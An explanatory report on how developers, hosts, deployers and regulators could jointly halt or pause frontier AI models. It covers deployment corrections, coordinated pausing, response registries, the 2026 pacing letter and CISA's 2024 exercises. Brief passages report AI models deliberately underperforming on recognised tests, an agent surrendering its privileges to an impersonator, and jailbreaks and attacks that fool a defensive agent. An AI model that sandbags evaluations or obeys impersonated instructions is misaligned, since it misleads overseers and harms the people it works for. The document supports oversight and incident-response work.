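# Joint, Rehearsed Procedures for Deploying and Halting Frontier AI Systems

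## What a joint plan for deploying and halting a model must contain

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known families. Each belongs to one company, but several kinds of organisation run it. The developer trains the model. Cloud companies, the hosts, supply the computers it runs on. Outside evaluators test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Other businesses, the deployers, build services on it, from customer-service chatbots to agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, using tools such as email and web browsers.

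Halting a model means stopping its training, its running or people's access to it, wholly or in part. A joint plan is a single written procedure that several organisations share for releasing, monitoring, halting and restarting a model. Suppliers, customers and competitors have to keep the plan current together, which is difficult, and people in a real emergency often don't do what they rehearsed.

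### Who controls a hosted model

In a hypothetical deployment, customers use a model over the internet without ever receiving a copy. The developer holds the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. It lets evaluators test the model, sets the safeguards and picks the release date. It may use a staged release, opening access to a small share of customers first and widening it only if measurements stay normal. Then it copies the weights to data centres. Some of these only rent machines to the developer, while others belong to cloud companies that sell access to the model to their own customers.

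Once a model is offered through cloud companies and deployers' apps, no single company can see or control all of its use. The developer can close the accounts of customers who signed up with it directly, but cloud customers have accounts with the cloud company, and people using a deployer's app have accounts only with the deployer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for restricting models after release, notes that these second-order users are harder to identify. Monitoring is also divided, so a misuse campaign spread over three hosts may look unremarkable in each host's logs.

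Suppose that three months later the developer wants the model stopped everywhere. It shuts down the servers it runs itself. It contacts the cloud companies, and each must disable its own copies. The deployers must move their products to another model or switch them off, and if the products are agents they have a further job. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. A separate program, which holds the passwords and digital keys, sends the email. That program can outlive the model's last word. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, and every one of them leaves something going:

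| Where the halt falls | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | A program that may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | A program that someone can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The agent's program, with requests to tools already under way |
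| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already bought, since export controls govern purchase and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, and possibly corrupted logs |

A developer that serves its model only from machines it controls can almost halt it alone. It can stop all new output, but it cannot cancel a payment that a deployer's agent has already ordered. A host can shut down its own machines, but copies at other hosts keep running, and a deployer can withdraw only its own product out of thousands. Evaluators may be the first to see the danger but have no way to halt the model.

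Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and run it on their own machine without contacting the developer, who then has no account to close and no server to shut down. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models, and a developer has no more control over a stolen copy. In a case from July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in, and commercial hosted models refused to process the attack data. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. No outside provider could have refused or ended this legitimate use. Cloud companies still have some control over open models, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing, mostly in big data centres. A cloud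 company can shut down an open model that runs on its premises, but not a copy in someone's office.

### Five kinds of deployment correction

Most problems with a released model call for a milder response than switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues use "deployment correction" to mean any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, and they sort these restrictions into five kinds.

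1. User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones. OpenAI's block on users in Italy in 2023 is a real case.
2. Access frequency limits slow everyone down. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company restores a cap on prompts per hour after users build agents that run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government.
3. Capability or feature restrictions take away something the model can do. A filter might block any output that resembles malware or the genome of a virus.
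4. Use case restrictions put certain applications off limits, such as self-driving cars, or stop the model from browsing the web.
5. Shutdown runs from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days.

Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate far longer to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies rely on. They recommend that developers and such customers agree in advance on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software, or human operators. A developer could also keep a short list of essential customers connected while cutting off everyone else. In a second invented scenario, the company rejects this option because attackers with a strong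 enough hacking model could break into the approved accounts.

Even mild corrections require several organisations to act, because a cap on prompts at one host does little if the same user can open an account at another. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, assigns containment tasks roughly according to who holds each control. Model providers cut off access, isolate the servers or roll back to an earlier version known to be safe. Deployers disable the affected applications and the connections to them.

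### Sharing, reporting and response

Companies already exchange a good deal of information about AI risks, but that does not make them ready to act. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments. The Forum's members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing the harm and recovering from it while the event is still going on.

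A joint plan is mainly a means of response. A shared warning may trigger it, and a report to a regulator may be one of its steps, but neither stops a model. The Forum itself warns against assuming that a duty to report creates an ability to respond. The EU's AI Act, for example, specifies who notifies whom but not who acts first. Perez describes the relations between companies under the Act as a chain of notifications in which a deployer that suspends a risky system informs the provider and the authority, and a provider that takes corrective action informs its distributors and deployers.

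The Forum describes a response led by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams, with outsiders in support. This works well for a break-in at one company but less well for a model running at five hosts, because outsiders there have to carry out most of the halt.

### The parts of the plan

A usable joint plan has eight parts: triggers, halt authority, contacts, steps, proof that the halt worked, restart criteria, exercises, and one owner of the current version.

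A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that starts a step of the plan. O'Brien and colleagues give an example for biological weapons. If there is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps only safety-critical customers on the model and moves everyone else to its predecessor. Companies' published policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's commitment to pause development a score of 25%, partly because the company had not specified what would trigger a pause or how it would carry one out. A trigger can also be too sensitive, because staff who see false alarms every day stop taking them seriously.

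A joint plan must say who has the authority to order a halt, which is hard to decide. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) makes the case on both sides. The provider knows the model best, but it lacks the context in which a deployer uses it, and so may misjudge what a halt would break. California's rule for oil refineries suggests a possible solution. Perez recounts that the rule, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, lets any employee recommend a shutdown and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A joint plan could let every party halt its own part immediately, but allow only a few named people to order a general halt. Those people need deputies who can act when they are unavailable. In a third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader on duty shuts the model down alone,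 as the playbook permits.

A joint plan must provide both the authority to halt a model and a working control for doing so, because either is useless without the other. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 records of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases such as fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked anyone with clear legal authority, while cases involving agents and physical machines mostly lacked the technical means. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because language models did the classification.

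The plan must name contacts at each organisation who can act at any hour, and include a way to check that a message is genuine, because attackers have reason to forge a halt order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

The plan must specify the order of the shutdown steps. A chemical plant controls heat and pressure while it runs, so stopping it abruptly can cause the release its operators are trying to prevent. Similarly, stopping an AI agent abruptly can leave unfinished work, such as scheduled tasks and half-completed changes to a database. If a host cuts the power first, it may also destroy the logs of what the agent did.

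The plan must require measurements to prove that a halt worked, because a message reading "done" shows only that someone believes it did. The measurements must show that each host has stopped serving requests, that test requests from outside fail, and that the agent's old keys no longer grant access to anything.

Restart criteria are the conditions for resuming halted work or access. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the situation that made containment necessary. Developers face commercial pressure to restart early because service contracts often promise a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write exceptions into those contracts before they need them.

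A joint plan needs exercises and an owner to stay current. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists nine topics for an organisation's incident policy, the last of which is who will revise it. This matters more when several organisations share a plan, because each can easily end up with a different version and different telephone numbers. One named owner should issue the current version and make sure that every after-action review, the written account of what an exercise or incident showed, leads to changes with a person responsible for each.

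### What an exercise can reveal

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented incident without touching any system. In-Q-Tel's version lasts an hour. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, brought companies, the US government and foreign participants together for two such exercises in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. These discussions take little effort and are good at exposing disagreement. For example, two companies may each learn that they expected the other to give the order to halt a model. But participants don't learn whether the order would work or how long it would take, because they only describe steps such as revoking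 keys.

In a functional exercise, people do their jobs on simulated systems. The engineer on duty receives the alert, finds the contact list, calls the hosts and types commands into a mock console. This exposes dead phone numbers, missing permissions and slow handovers. However, the simulated system responds as its designers expect the real one to.

Only a live drill, in which staff operate the real controls on real or duplicate systems, tests the controls themselves. It can uncover an unlisted copy of the model, or a product that fails when the model is unavailable. It can also cause an outage, so organisations often use duplicates, although these have no real customers depending on them. A drill also doesn't fully reproduce the pressure of a real event, because the person giving the order knows that the interruption is scheduled and that service will soon be restored.

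The procedure gap is the difference between a procedure as written or rehearsed and what people and systems actually do. In aviation, for example, when an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too high, the pilot has the means and authority to abandon the landing and go around, and the rules require it. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study which found that pilots do so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches. Safety researchers have several theories about why practice drifts from procedure. A gap does not prove that anyone made a mistake, since people sometimes depart from a plan because the plan is wrong.

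### How long a halt takes

The time it takes to halt a model has six parts. Detecting runs from the start of the trouble until someone notices it. Tracing the source ends when someone knows which model, account or agent is responsible. Deciding ends when someone orders the halt, telling the other parties ends when they have all received the order, executing ends when each party has operated its controls, and confirming ends when measurements show that the model has stopped. The sequence can vary. For example, a host may cut off suspicious traffic long before anyone has traced it.

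Where the hosts work in parallel, the slowest sets the time:

time to a halt = detecting + tracing + deciding + the largest, over all hosts, of (telling + executing + confirming)

If five hosts receive the order at the same moment and each independently has a 0.95 probability of finishing within an hour, the probability that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Nearly one halt in four would overrun, even though each host looks dependable on its own. With ten hosts, the probability that all finish in time falls to about 0.60. To raise it to 0.95 with five hosts, each host would need a probability of about 0.99.

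Real hosts are not independent. They may share a faulty tool and fail together, in which case the joint probability could rise as high as 0.95. It cannot fall below 0.75, because the chance that at least one of the five fails is at most five times 0.05, or 0.25. The figure of 0.77 for independent hosts is therefore close to the worst case. The average finishing time understates how long all five hosts take. If finishing times follow an exponential distribution, in which most hosts are quick and a few are very slow, the average host in this example needs 20 minutes and the slowest of the five needs 46 on average. Calling the hosts one after another adds further delay. If each call takes ten minutes, the fifth begins forty minutes after the first.

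The early intervals may still be much longer than the later ones. If detection takes three days, cutting the hosts' time from an hour to half an hour barely shortens the total. An exercise that begins after the alarm has sounded and the source is known leaves out the intervals that could matter most.

### Whether such a plan exists

By autumn 2026 no developer, host or government appears to have published a joint plan with these parts. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI (version dated 4 October 2026). Seven contain binding requirements to stop something. None provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying development or withholding release, but in Perez's reading none covers a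 model already running.

There are many proposals for joint plans. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues urged developers, regulators and cloud companies to write a shared playbook setting out each party's information, powers and duties in various incidents. Three years later *AI Security Priorities* still lists response playbooks as something to develop, and ranks them third for cost-effectiveness. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility for each type of threat to a standing group before any incident, through a voluntary pilot that has not yet begun. The response frameworks that Gruetzemacher lists, from RAND, Apollo Research and others, are also proposals. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still calls for clearer responsibilities and points of coordination, arguing that no single country or actor can easily cover the whole chain from evaluation to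 response.

The closest public document to such a plan is the collaboration playbook for which CISA held its two exercises. It covers how governments and companies share information and work together on AI security incidents, which is quite different from taking a named model out of service at every host. Developers and cloud companies may well have private arrangements in their contracts. If so, the deployers who would have to carry out part of the halt have probably never seen them.

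## Coordinated pausing: a proposal for developers to stop together

A joint plan for halting one model does not cover rival models. Frontier developers use similar methods at similar scale, so when one finds that its model can help design a pathogen, the others' models may already have the same ability or gain it within months. A developer that stops alone gives up its lead and leaves much of the danger in place.

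In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that whenever one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others all pause related work until they have analysed the danger and put precautions in place. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That result doesn't settle whether rivals should pause as well. The argument for pausing together is largely about incentives, because a developer loses less ground if its competitors pause too.

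### The five steps

The scheme begins with the developer or an outside evaluator testing each frontier model for abilities such as finding software flaws, helping someone make a biological weapon or manipulating people. The evaluator has to get the model to behave dangerously to learn whether it is capable of doing so. Alaga and Schuett compare some of these tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it.

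If a model shows the ability, it has failed the evaluation, and its developer pauses. The developer stops training that model and similar ones, doesn't release them, restricts access to any that customers already use, and stops publishing research that would help others build such models. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether the developer should also stop doing the research.

The other developers then receive notice directly from the developer, through a public announcement, or from a third party such as an auditor. They pause their own similar models and related publications.

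During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, guards its weights against theft and works out why it failed. It may retrain the model, or plan a release that limits who can use it and whether it can reach the internet. The other developers strengthen their safeguards where the finding applies to them.

Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could tune its model until it barely passed the test it had failed.

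### Who enforces the pause

Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of the scheme. The steps stay the same, but different people carry them out.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who notifies the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside evaluators | Nobody in particular, since results are public | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
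| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to arrange and the weakest. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions, because public attention fades and a profitable model may be worth more to a company than its reputation. A pausing agreement binds the companies by contract, but a developer can still pay the penalty and carry on. In one variation, the Frontier Model Forum would make pausing a condition of membership, so each company would make its promise to the Forum rather than to its competitors.

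"Coordinated Pausing" considers a mutual auditor, hired by all the developers, the option that comes closest to being both useful and achievable. The auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, and its access to the models would let it check, at least partly, that a pause was real. Developers may not want to give one auditor that much power. If they hire different auditors instead, the auditors have to agree on what counts as a failure, and a developer can look for a lenient one.

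In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want a legal duty to pause, because a threat to public safety calls for a decision by someone with democratic authority. That requires a regulator who can receive a warning and act on it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable public arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of those governments would have to build these arrangements before they could use them to enforce a pause.

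### An invented discovery

Suppose four developers build frontier models. Alder, Birch and Cedar share an auditor, and Dogwood has declined to join them. One Monday the auditor tests a model that Alder is still training, and in three of ten attempts the model breaks into a copy of a water company's control network.

Somebody must now decide whether three out of ten is a failure. Alaga and Schuett don't set the danger threshold, but they want it high enough that pauses are rare and low enough to catch dangerous models. False alarms matter more in coordinated pausing than for a developer acting alone. Suppose six developers each test four models a year, and each test independently has a 2% chance of failing a harmless model. A developer pausing alone would have a false alarm in about 8% of years. If any failure stops all six, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year's 24 tests is 1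 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%.

In the example, the contract counts a single success by the model as a failed evaluation, so Alder stops its training run that afternoon. Alder also sells a smaller model with the same design to thousands of businesses. Under the scheme, Alder must restrict access to similar models, but "similar" is not defined. Alaga and Schuett mention design, size, training data and computing power as possible measures, and the smaller model matches on design but not on size. If Alder does include the smaller model, its hosts and deployers have to carry out much of the halt, but none of the five steps mentions them.

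The auditor calls Birch and Cedar. Dogwood hears rumours and keeps training. Birch's newest model has a different design from Alder's but took about as much computing power to train, and it passed the same test two months ago. The contract would have to specify whether an old pass still counts. Cedar has already published the weights of a model much like Alder's and can't withdraw the copies. Alaga and Schuett anticipate this problem and ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

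Six weeks later Alder has retrained its model, and the new version fails all ten of its break-in attempts. This is weak evidence, because a model that still succeeded one time in four would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests. To rule out a success rate of 3% with similar confidence, the auditor would need about a hundred failed attempts. Birch, whose model never failed a test, has been asking to restart since the second week. Under voluntary pausing it would have restarted without asking. Here the auditor has to decide, mostly on its own judgment, how many more weeks of revenue Birch should lose because of the remaining doubt.

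### Competition law

Alaga and Schuett worry most that coordinated pausing could violate competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement among the leading suppliers to stop improving or selling a product looks a lot like what these laws forbid. US courts may also reject a defence based on a public benefit such as safety.

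Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Each developer could promise to pause without discussing it with the others. Notices could go through an auditor or regulator and leave out commercial secrets. Participants should not punish companies that stay out, and should avoid restrictions on price or output that let them profit. The last condition is hard to meet because a pause restricts output almost by definition. A court might ask whether the developers were using safety as a pretext to keep selling older models without lowering their prices.

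The legally safest arrangement is the least coordinated, because companies that never discuss their promises can't agree on what "similar" means or when to restart. Even then, a court could look past their separate contracts if the common purpose was for everyone to stop at once. Official backing would be more dependable. Alaga and Schuett point to Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under the Act. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. US stock exchanges, which compete for trades, also share a trading halt under their regulator's supervision.

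This legal analysis dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett say they aren't antitrust experts, and they mistakenly describe the UK's Competition and Markets Authority as an EU body. Developers would need proper legal advice before signing anything.

### Weak tests, leaks and outsiders

A developer that never finds a dangerous capability never has to pause, so the scheme gives it a reason to test badly. It might also train a model just to pass the tests. To counter this, Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions, long evaluations with people involved at several stages, and outside auditors. An auditor also has to confirm that the model it tested is the one released to the public. With GPT-4, the tested and released versions differed. One remedy is to compute a hash of the tested model's weights, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and have the hosts check it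 against the copy they are running.

These measures deal with dishonest developers, but a test can also mislead an honest one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. The results may mislead an outside auditor just as easily.

Developers also have reasons to fail a test on purpose. A leading developer might report a false danger to hold up its rivals, and one that has fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett rely on transparent testing and whistleblowers to expose this, since faking a result would take the cooperation of several teams.

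A further objection is that the notice itself could spread the danger. From a notice that a certain kind of model, trained in a certain way, can break into water systems, readers would learn that this is possible and roughly how to achieve it. Alaga and Schuett would stop the publication of related research for this reason, but they don't apply the same reasoning to the notice. A vague notice would reveal less, but Birch and Cedar need details to work out which of their models resemble Alder's, and without those details they must either stop everything or guess.

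The mutual auditor can limit what Birch learns, because it already has access to every participant's models. It can compare them itself and tell Birch only which model to pause. Birch still learns that something has gone wrong somewhere, and may infer more from which of its models the auditor picked. Voluntary pausing reveals the most, because it relies on published results.

Developers who don't join the agreement are harder to deal with. If Dogwood stays out and is four months behind Alder, it will reach the same ability in about four months whatever the others do. The pause then mainly gives people those months for work such as repairing the flaws in water companies' systems. Cloud companies could help by refusing computing power to developers during a pause, though this works best against companies that agree to pause and then cheat.

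Alaga and Schuett thought the danger of Chinese companies catching up was overblown. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The last expectation has held up poorly. GLM 5.2, the model Hugging Face used to finish investigating its break-in, comes from a Chinese company.

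### Exchanging plans beforehand

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives an economic explanation for why developers haven't arranged to pause together, even though so many experts favour pausing. Company safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what several organisations would do together if prevention failed. Preparing for that is a public good, because everyone benefits while the cost falls on the few who must slow down or keep people on standby. Suppose a response team costs a developer $20 million a year and prevents $100 million in expected harm, of which $5 million would have fallen on the developer. The team is worth having overall, but the developer loses $15 million by paying for it.

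Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. Publishing a trigger leaves them less freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors, and a badly chosen one causes expensive false alarms. Uncertainty about what others will do makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which players could pay to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much money was needed, even though they wanted it to succeed. Companies can talk to each other and sign contracts, so the problem may be less severe for them than in the games, but the same reasoning applies to a developer unsure whether its rivals would stop.

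Mengesha proposes that organisations show one another their if-then plans before an emergency happens. A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry, a collection of hypothetical emergencies and each organisation's planned response. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the answers, which could reveal plans that look sensible separately but fail together. For example, a developer may expect the host to cut off a runaway agent as soon as the host sees strange traffic, while the host plans to wait for the developer's instructions, so the agent would keep running.

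The registry would reward good plans with, for instance, lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. Companies might also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A first version could omit most of this, but it would need some scenarios, willing participants, someone to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises.

Coordinated pausing prescribes one response for everybody, whereas the registry lets each organisation choose its own and makes the mismatches visible. The registry's flexibility makes it easier to join but also to abuse. Mengesha concedes that organisations may file detailed plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Openness can also reveal unwelcome intentions. For example, Anthropic has proposed that a developer may lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without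 them. That is a clear if-then plan, but if several companies adopted it, one company's carelessness could loosen the safeguards of all the others.

Restricted access would keep the most sensitive plans away from attackers, and using a public authority as an intermediary might ease the competition problem. The proposal is based on theory and on comparisons with nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. No such registry exists yet, so it is unclear whether companies would report to it truthfully.

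### Spotting trouble across companies

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, from July 2026, borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators realised that individually acceptable risks could add up to a collapse. In its early-warning system, finders, such as company test teams and outside researchers, report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse ranks the reports by severity and passes them to defenders, which are standing groups for each type of threat. The defenders have playbooks for measures such as isolating networks and revoking access.

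The clearinghouse would also look for patterns that no company can see alone. It might notice that the same jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, had worked on two companies' models within a few weeks. Coordinated pausing starts only after one model fails, so it could miss a weakness that looked minor at each company.

The response is also more gradual. The clearinghouse would calculate how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

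compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. If a company connects a model to enough systems to raise its reach from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall score rises fivefold, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A higher score, too little expert testing, or behaviour that breaks down under attack brings tighter controls, such as less access to tools, slower deployment and compulsory audits. Under this system, Birch might have faced a few extra restrictions instead of a six-week stop.

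Unlike Alaga and Schuett's five steps, the design includes rehearsals. Teams would rehearse their response to a theft by an insider or a sudden jump in capability at several companies, and measure how quickly the clearinghouse sorted the reports and how many defenders acted on them. They would then use the results to revise the playbooks.

The system covers only models that developers use internally, so it would not coordinate a halt across hosts and deployers. The two US agencies *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests for the clearinghouse have no power to demand reports. The scores are untested, and the paper acknowledges that ratios borrowed from banking could create false assurance. It also warns that a government could misuse the reports to spy on or coerce companies, and recommends legal limits on the use of the reports and an expiry date for the powers. Mengesha's registry would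 need similar protection.

### What developers have endorsed

By mid-2026, employees of AI companies were asking for something similar. On 28 July, 1,134 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among the signatories.

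The letter asks for the means to slow down but, as Fortune (2026) points out, does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they don't want a pause. The signatories' comments on the letter's website show how little they had settled. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, even though the letter is addressed to Washington.

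The signatures were also unevenly spread. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day of its release, lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everyone else, including Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest cloud companies. Apart from Google, which hosts models as well as developing them, the companies that would have to switch models off are almost absent.

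OpenAI supported the letter as a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. The statement gives no criteria for deciding when that time has come.

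Amodei had already moved towards a legal duty. In June 2026 Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside an essay by Amodei. In September he proposed three steps in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no matching pledge. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

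Embedded evaluators could become part of a working procedure, since they would be well placed to run the tests and confirm that developers had actually paused. Industry coordination and global cooperation remain intentions until someone specifies what triggers a pause and who must respond. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their own work in 2026, but they did so independently.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and it has no legal force. If the signatories chose the same auditor and allowed it to warn the others, they would have an early form of Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor. As of early October, none of them appears to have promised to stop when a rival's model fails a test.

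## The exercises held so far

Developers, cloud companies and the US government have rehearsed an AI emergency together at least twice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran both exercises in 2024 and used them to write a playbook. CISA was mainly concerned with how companies and agencies would warn and help one another after an attack on an AI system, and the exercises barely touched on halting a model.

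### Two exercises in 2024

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's standing partnership with private companies, ran the first exercise on 13 June 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). More than 50 AI specialists took part in the four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia.

CISA named thirteen companies that took part, including OpenAI, which develops models; Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which host them; NVIDIA, which makes the chips; and several smaller companies that sell protection for AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also sent people. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not named, but they may also have taken part, because the list ends with unnamed "other leading technology firms".

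In the scenario, hackers got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes three modules, with some government participants excluded at first. This was presumably to make the companies decide when to call them in. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that CISA had not disclosed what the incident was, but WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a security notice for water utilities, pointed out that CISA did publish the scenario document.

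The participants had to work out what to tell one another and how to act on it. Suppose the organisation in the scenario is a hospital group. Its security staff notice that colleagues have opened six hostile emails that the agent should have stopped. They have to decide whether the agent has just missed a few messages or someone has learned to fool it. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the host or developer may have records of the requests it received, but only the hospital knows which emails were hostile, so neither can easily reconstruct the attack alone. The hospital must choose whether to hand over emails that may contain patients' details, and the developer must choose whether to warn other customers before it knows they are at risk.

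This incident hardly requires anyone to halt a model. The hospital can disconnect its own agent and go back to an ordinary spam filter without help from the developer or the host. A wider halt would come up only if the weakness lay in the model itself, so that the same trick worked on every product built on it. The developer would then have to decide whether to leave thousands of customers exposed or cut them all off, and each host would have to carry out the decision.

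The clearest practical result was better knowledge of whom to contact. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA find the right people to call at each company when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies do the same in government. A joint plan needs these contacts, but they go out of date quickly. If each of the thirteen companies had a 15% chance of changing its contact in any year, between three and four of the names would be wrong on average after two years, and the chance that all thirteen were still right would be under 2%. The companies also change. Among those on CISA's list, Cisco has since bought Robust Intelligence, and Palo Alto Networks has bought Protect AI.

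CISA held the second exercise later in 2024 to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were building AI into their own systems. This brought in more of the deployers, who depend on AI systems and would have to keep a bank or a power network running without them. With a draft to criticise, participants could find errors in the written instructions, such as a wrong contact, as well as the kind of gap they could already find in June, such as nobody knowing whom to call.

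It is hard to tell how much the draft changed as a result. CISA published the scenario for the first exercise but apparently not for the second, and neither appears to have a public after-action review. Without one, people who did not take part cannot link problems found during an exercise to changes in the text, or see who had to make those changes.

### From the exercises to the playbook

CISA (2025) released the playbook on 14 January 2025, about two weeks after its original deadline. Its working title during the exercises was "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", but CISA published it as "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook".

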